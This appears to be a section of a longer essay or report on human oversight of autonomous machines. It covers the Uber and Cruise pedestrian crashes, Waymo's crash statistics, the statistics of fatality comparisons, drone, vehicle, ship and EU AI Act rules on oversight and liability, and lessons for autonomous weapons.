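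Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the safety driver to act during that second, but the software did not alert her when the pause began. If the car still could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with this braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

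Uber relied on the safety driver to decide when to brake in an emergency, but she was not watching the road. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her distraction by her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes.

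Footage from inside the car shows how poorly the supervision worked. While the car was moving on public roads, the driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. People tend to stop checking a machine during long stretches without incident. Uber's test fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times, and this driver was on her second lap of the evening.

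In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, but the outcome also fits Elish's account of operators who take the blame for a system that others designed.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi had no safety driver. According to Fortune (2024), it hit her and stopped, but its software classified the crash as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet (about six metres). She survived with severe injuries.

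According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car's software had not detected where the pedestrian was, had misjudged which part of the car hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. According to the agency, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles because they might try to pull over after a collision when they should stay still.

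Much of the detailed evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from Exponent and one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and Koopman (2024) relies on both. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors, and that its report omits GM's internal discussions. That is a good reason to doubt that the report fully describes the management failures, but less reason to doubt the technical sequence, since it was damaging to Cruise.

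The failure was the decision to move again after stopping, which no person made at the time. Engineers had decided beforehand that a car should leave the traffic lane after some kinds of collision, which is sensible if another car has scraped its door. But this car had hit something it could not identify or locate, so it should have stayed still until a person had looked at the camera images. Requiring that check would block more lanes after minor crashes, but it would not depend on the software classifying the crash correctly.

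Asking a person for help works only if the software recognises that it is uncertain. In this case, Cruise's software acted on a wrong classification instead of waiting for a person to decide.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to the company, the state's reasons included a failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. A regulator who was not at the scene depends on the company for most of the evidence, so human oversight of robotaxis has to include checking what companies report.

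### Waymo's crash record

The newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers that Waymo lists is by its own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025). It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers compared the cars' crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drove most, and raised the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to police.

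They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, and reports that the two approaches give results in the same direction.

Waymo has since applied its method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The numbers below follow from the percentage reductions it reports.

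| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 |

These counts include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault. The differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the company produced the update itself, so independent research is valuable.

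The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published such a study in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an institute report rather than a journal article. The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

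Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That is 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% below the rate of about 4 for human drivers in the same places. Even with twice as many Waymo crashes, the rate would still have been about a third lower. About half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported, so their true crash rate is higher than the recorded one.

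The institute's results varied by city, however, with a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different outcomes over different periods, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistencies over which crashes are reportable to police may explain the institute's lower figure.

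Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones. Waymo explains that it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The comparison shows what happens when robotaxis replace average driving, but does not establish that they are safer than a careful driver. Neither study covers other robotaxi companies, because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

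Crash counts miss some harm. Streetsblog mentions robotaxis that stopped in bicycle lanes, passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles. The crash record also reflects the whole service, including the remote assistants. It is strong evidence that a car can be safe without constant human supervision, but it cannot show how safe the same car would be if nobody answered its requests.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

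Human drivers cause many deaths because they drive trillions of miles, but deaths are rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers.

The American rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.0000000109 per mile. Suppose driverless cars are exactly that deadly. The chance that they cover *n* miles without a death is

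(1 − 0.0000000109)^*n*.

To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, researchers need a distance at which this chance has fallen to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles, almost the distance required if there are no deaths, and it drives more than four million miles a week. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but a count that ignores fault has to include it. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

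The distance that must be driven without a death also depends on the human death rate used for comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would reduce the distance to 224 million miles. However, national figures include motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets. If the appropriate human rate for those streets were half the 2016 national rate, the distance would double to 550 million miles.

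Deaths per mile and vehicles in fatal crashes per mile are different rates, because a crash often involves more than one vehicle. The software also changes over the years it takes to accumulate the miles, so the total covers several versions, not just the current one.

Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant finding about deaths. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but software could in principle prevent many ordinary crashes and still make rare, lethal mistakes.

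### What the law requires of people

Major civilian rules differ mainly in whether a person must watch the vehicle, be ready to take over, or be responsible for the operation as a whole. None of them requires a person to approve each steering movement.

| Rule | What people must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US drone rules, Part 107 | Keep the drone in sight unless they have a waiver | In force; new rules for flights beyond sight proposed in August 2025 |
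| EU Regulation 2019/947 on drones | Obtain authorisation for most flights beyond sight, based on a risk assessment | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Take over on request, or run a licensed service if the car needs nobody on board to do so | Law since May 2024; government target for the full system is the second half of 2027 |
| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | Stay ready to take over when the car asks | In force since 2021 |
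| International Maritime Organization code for autonomous ships | Provide a master who is responsible for the ship | Voluntary code scheduled for May 2026; binding code planned for 2032 |

Under the proposed American drone rules, a company would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility and flight coordinators to watch the flights, instead of a pilot. Coordinators could order a drone to land or turn back but would not steer it by hand. The Federal Aviation Administration can change these details in a final rule.

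European law defines an autonomous drone flight as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. It allows some such flights, but requires the operator to assign the pilot's usual duties to someone beforehand. This comes close to the third view of human control, in which people set the limits before the machine acts.

The British Act treats a car as driving itself only if no one is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately if needed. A test car with a safety driver, like Uber's, would not meet that definition, however well it steered. The Act also requires safety principles that aim for the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is higher than that of the average driver in Waymo's comparison. In 2025 the government brought its planned pilots of commercial passenger services forward to spring 2026.

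Under the UN rule on lane keeping, a driver can let the car drive itself on suitable roads but must respond to a signal to take over. If she does not respond within about ten seconds, the car begins to stop. A UN working party endorsed a broader regulation on automated driving in January 2026, and the forum that adopts such rules was due to vote on it in June. An amendment to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic already lets an automated system meet the convention's requirement for a driver if national law allows it.

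The International Maritime Organization's working groups agreed that a human master should be responsible for a ship whatever its level of autonomy. The master need not be on board but must be able to intervene when necessary. This keeps responsibility clear, but a remote master may have to intervene over a satellite link. If the link is lost, the ship needs a safe response suited to its position, such as holding its place in open water or continuing out of a narrow channel.

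### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a more general rule on human oversight. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or serves as a safety component in managing road traffic. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse the system's output, and stop the system safely.

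Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for some police and border work.

Article 14 gives a sensible account of what an overseer needs, but making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own, because warnings seem to do little to help people catch a machine's errors.

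The article also does not apply directly to most of the machines in this section, because the Act leaves cars, civil drones and ships' equipment to their own safety laws. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new rules under those laws, so future vehicle regulations could set similar requirements for robotaxis.

The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

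The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force, the Act can apply to the police version but not to the army's. Europe's most detailed general rule on human oversight therefore does not apply to military systems such as loitering munitions, which the Act leaves to the laws of war and national policy.

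### Who is liable when no one is driving

If a British car injures someone while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, and the victim does not have to find the error in the software first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault.

The 2024 Act separates criminal guilt from compensation. A person in the driving seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but can become responsible again after the car has asked them to take over and given them enough time. The company behind the system can be fined or lose its authorisation. Giving regulators false or incomplete safety information can be a crime, which matters given the Cruise case.

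In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a software defect even if it was not careless. An injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, though courts can presume either in technically complex cases.

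The United States has no single national rule on who is liable when a driverless car causes harm. Victims usually rely on state laws on negligence and defective products, and companies often settle. Police used to have no driver to ticket for minor traffic offences, but since July 2026 police in California have been able to send the company a notice of the violation.

These arrangements reduce the responsibility gap by establishing in advance who pays, even if nobody deserves moral blame. They do not necessarily show which engineer or manager made a mistake. To find that out, investigators still need logs, software versions and a record of what remote assistants told the car.

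### Lessons for weapons

The Tempe crash is relevant to any weapon that fires unless a supervisor objects. Uber gave its safety driver a task that required constant attention, then failed to check that she was doing it. A navy that relies on a sailor to stop a wrong shot could make the same mistake. To avoid it, the navy would need to measure whether sailors notice errors in time, and keep any independent automatic safeguard switched on unless it has an equally good replacement.

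The Cruise crash shows why testers should examine what a machine does after something has gone wrong. They might test how a drone responds when it loses its link while a target moves into a crowd, or when it hits a vehicle that its software then misidentifies. A fallback that is safe in most cases, such as pulling over or continuing the mission, can be wrong in an unusual one.

Armed forces could also copy the practice of reporting errors alongside the amount of activity that produced them. A count of wrong strikes would mean little without the number of attacks, hours of searching and vehicles in view, just as Waymo's crash count means little without the miles its cars have driven. Much of this information would have to stay secret in wartime, but independent reviewers with clearance could still examine it. The British insurance scheme could also be a model for compensating victims of weapons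 without first proving fault.

The civilian fallback of stopping is harder to apply to weapons. A weapon's nearest equivalent to parking is often to hold fire, but that does not help against an incoming missile, and an enemy can deliberately create situations that make the weapon's software stop.

Waymo's safety record is not evidence of how safe autonomous weapons would be. Its cars drive in mapped cities, where the company has many chances to learn from small errors. A crash also usually leaves witnesses, damage and sensor data, whereas an army often cannot inspect what it has hit. Human error rates are less well documented for strikes than for driving.

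Everyone on a road wants cars to avoid hurting people, so fewer injuries are a clear improvement. An autonomous weapon, however, can kill someone when it works exactly as intended. Better accuracy may reduce the number of people it kills by mistake, but even a perfect comparison based on the robotaxi record would provide no evidence about whether software should have the authority to choose whom to kill intentionally.
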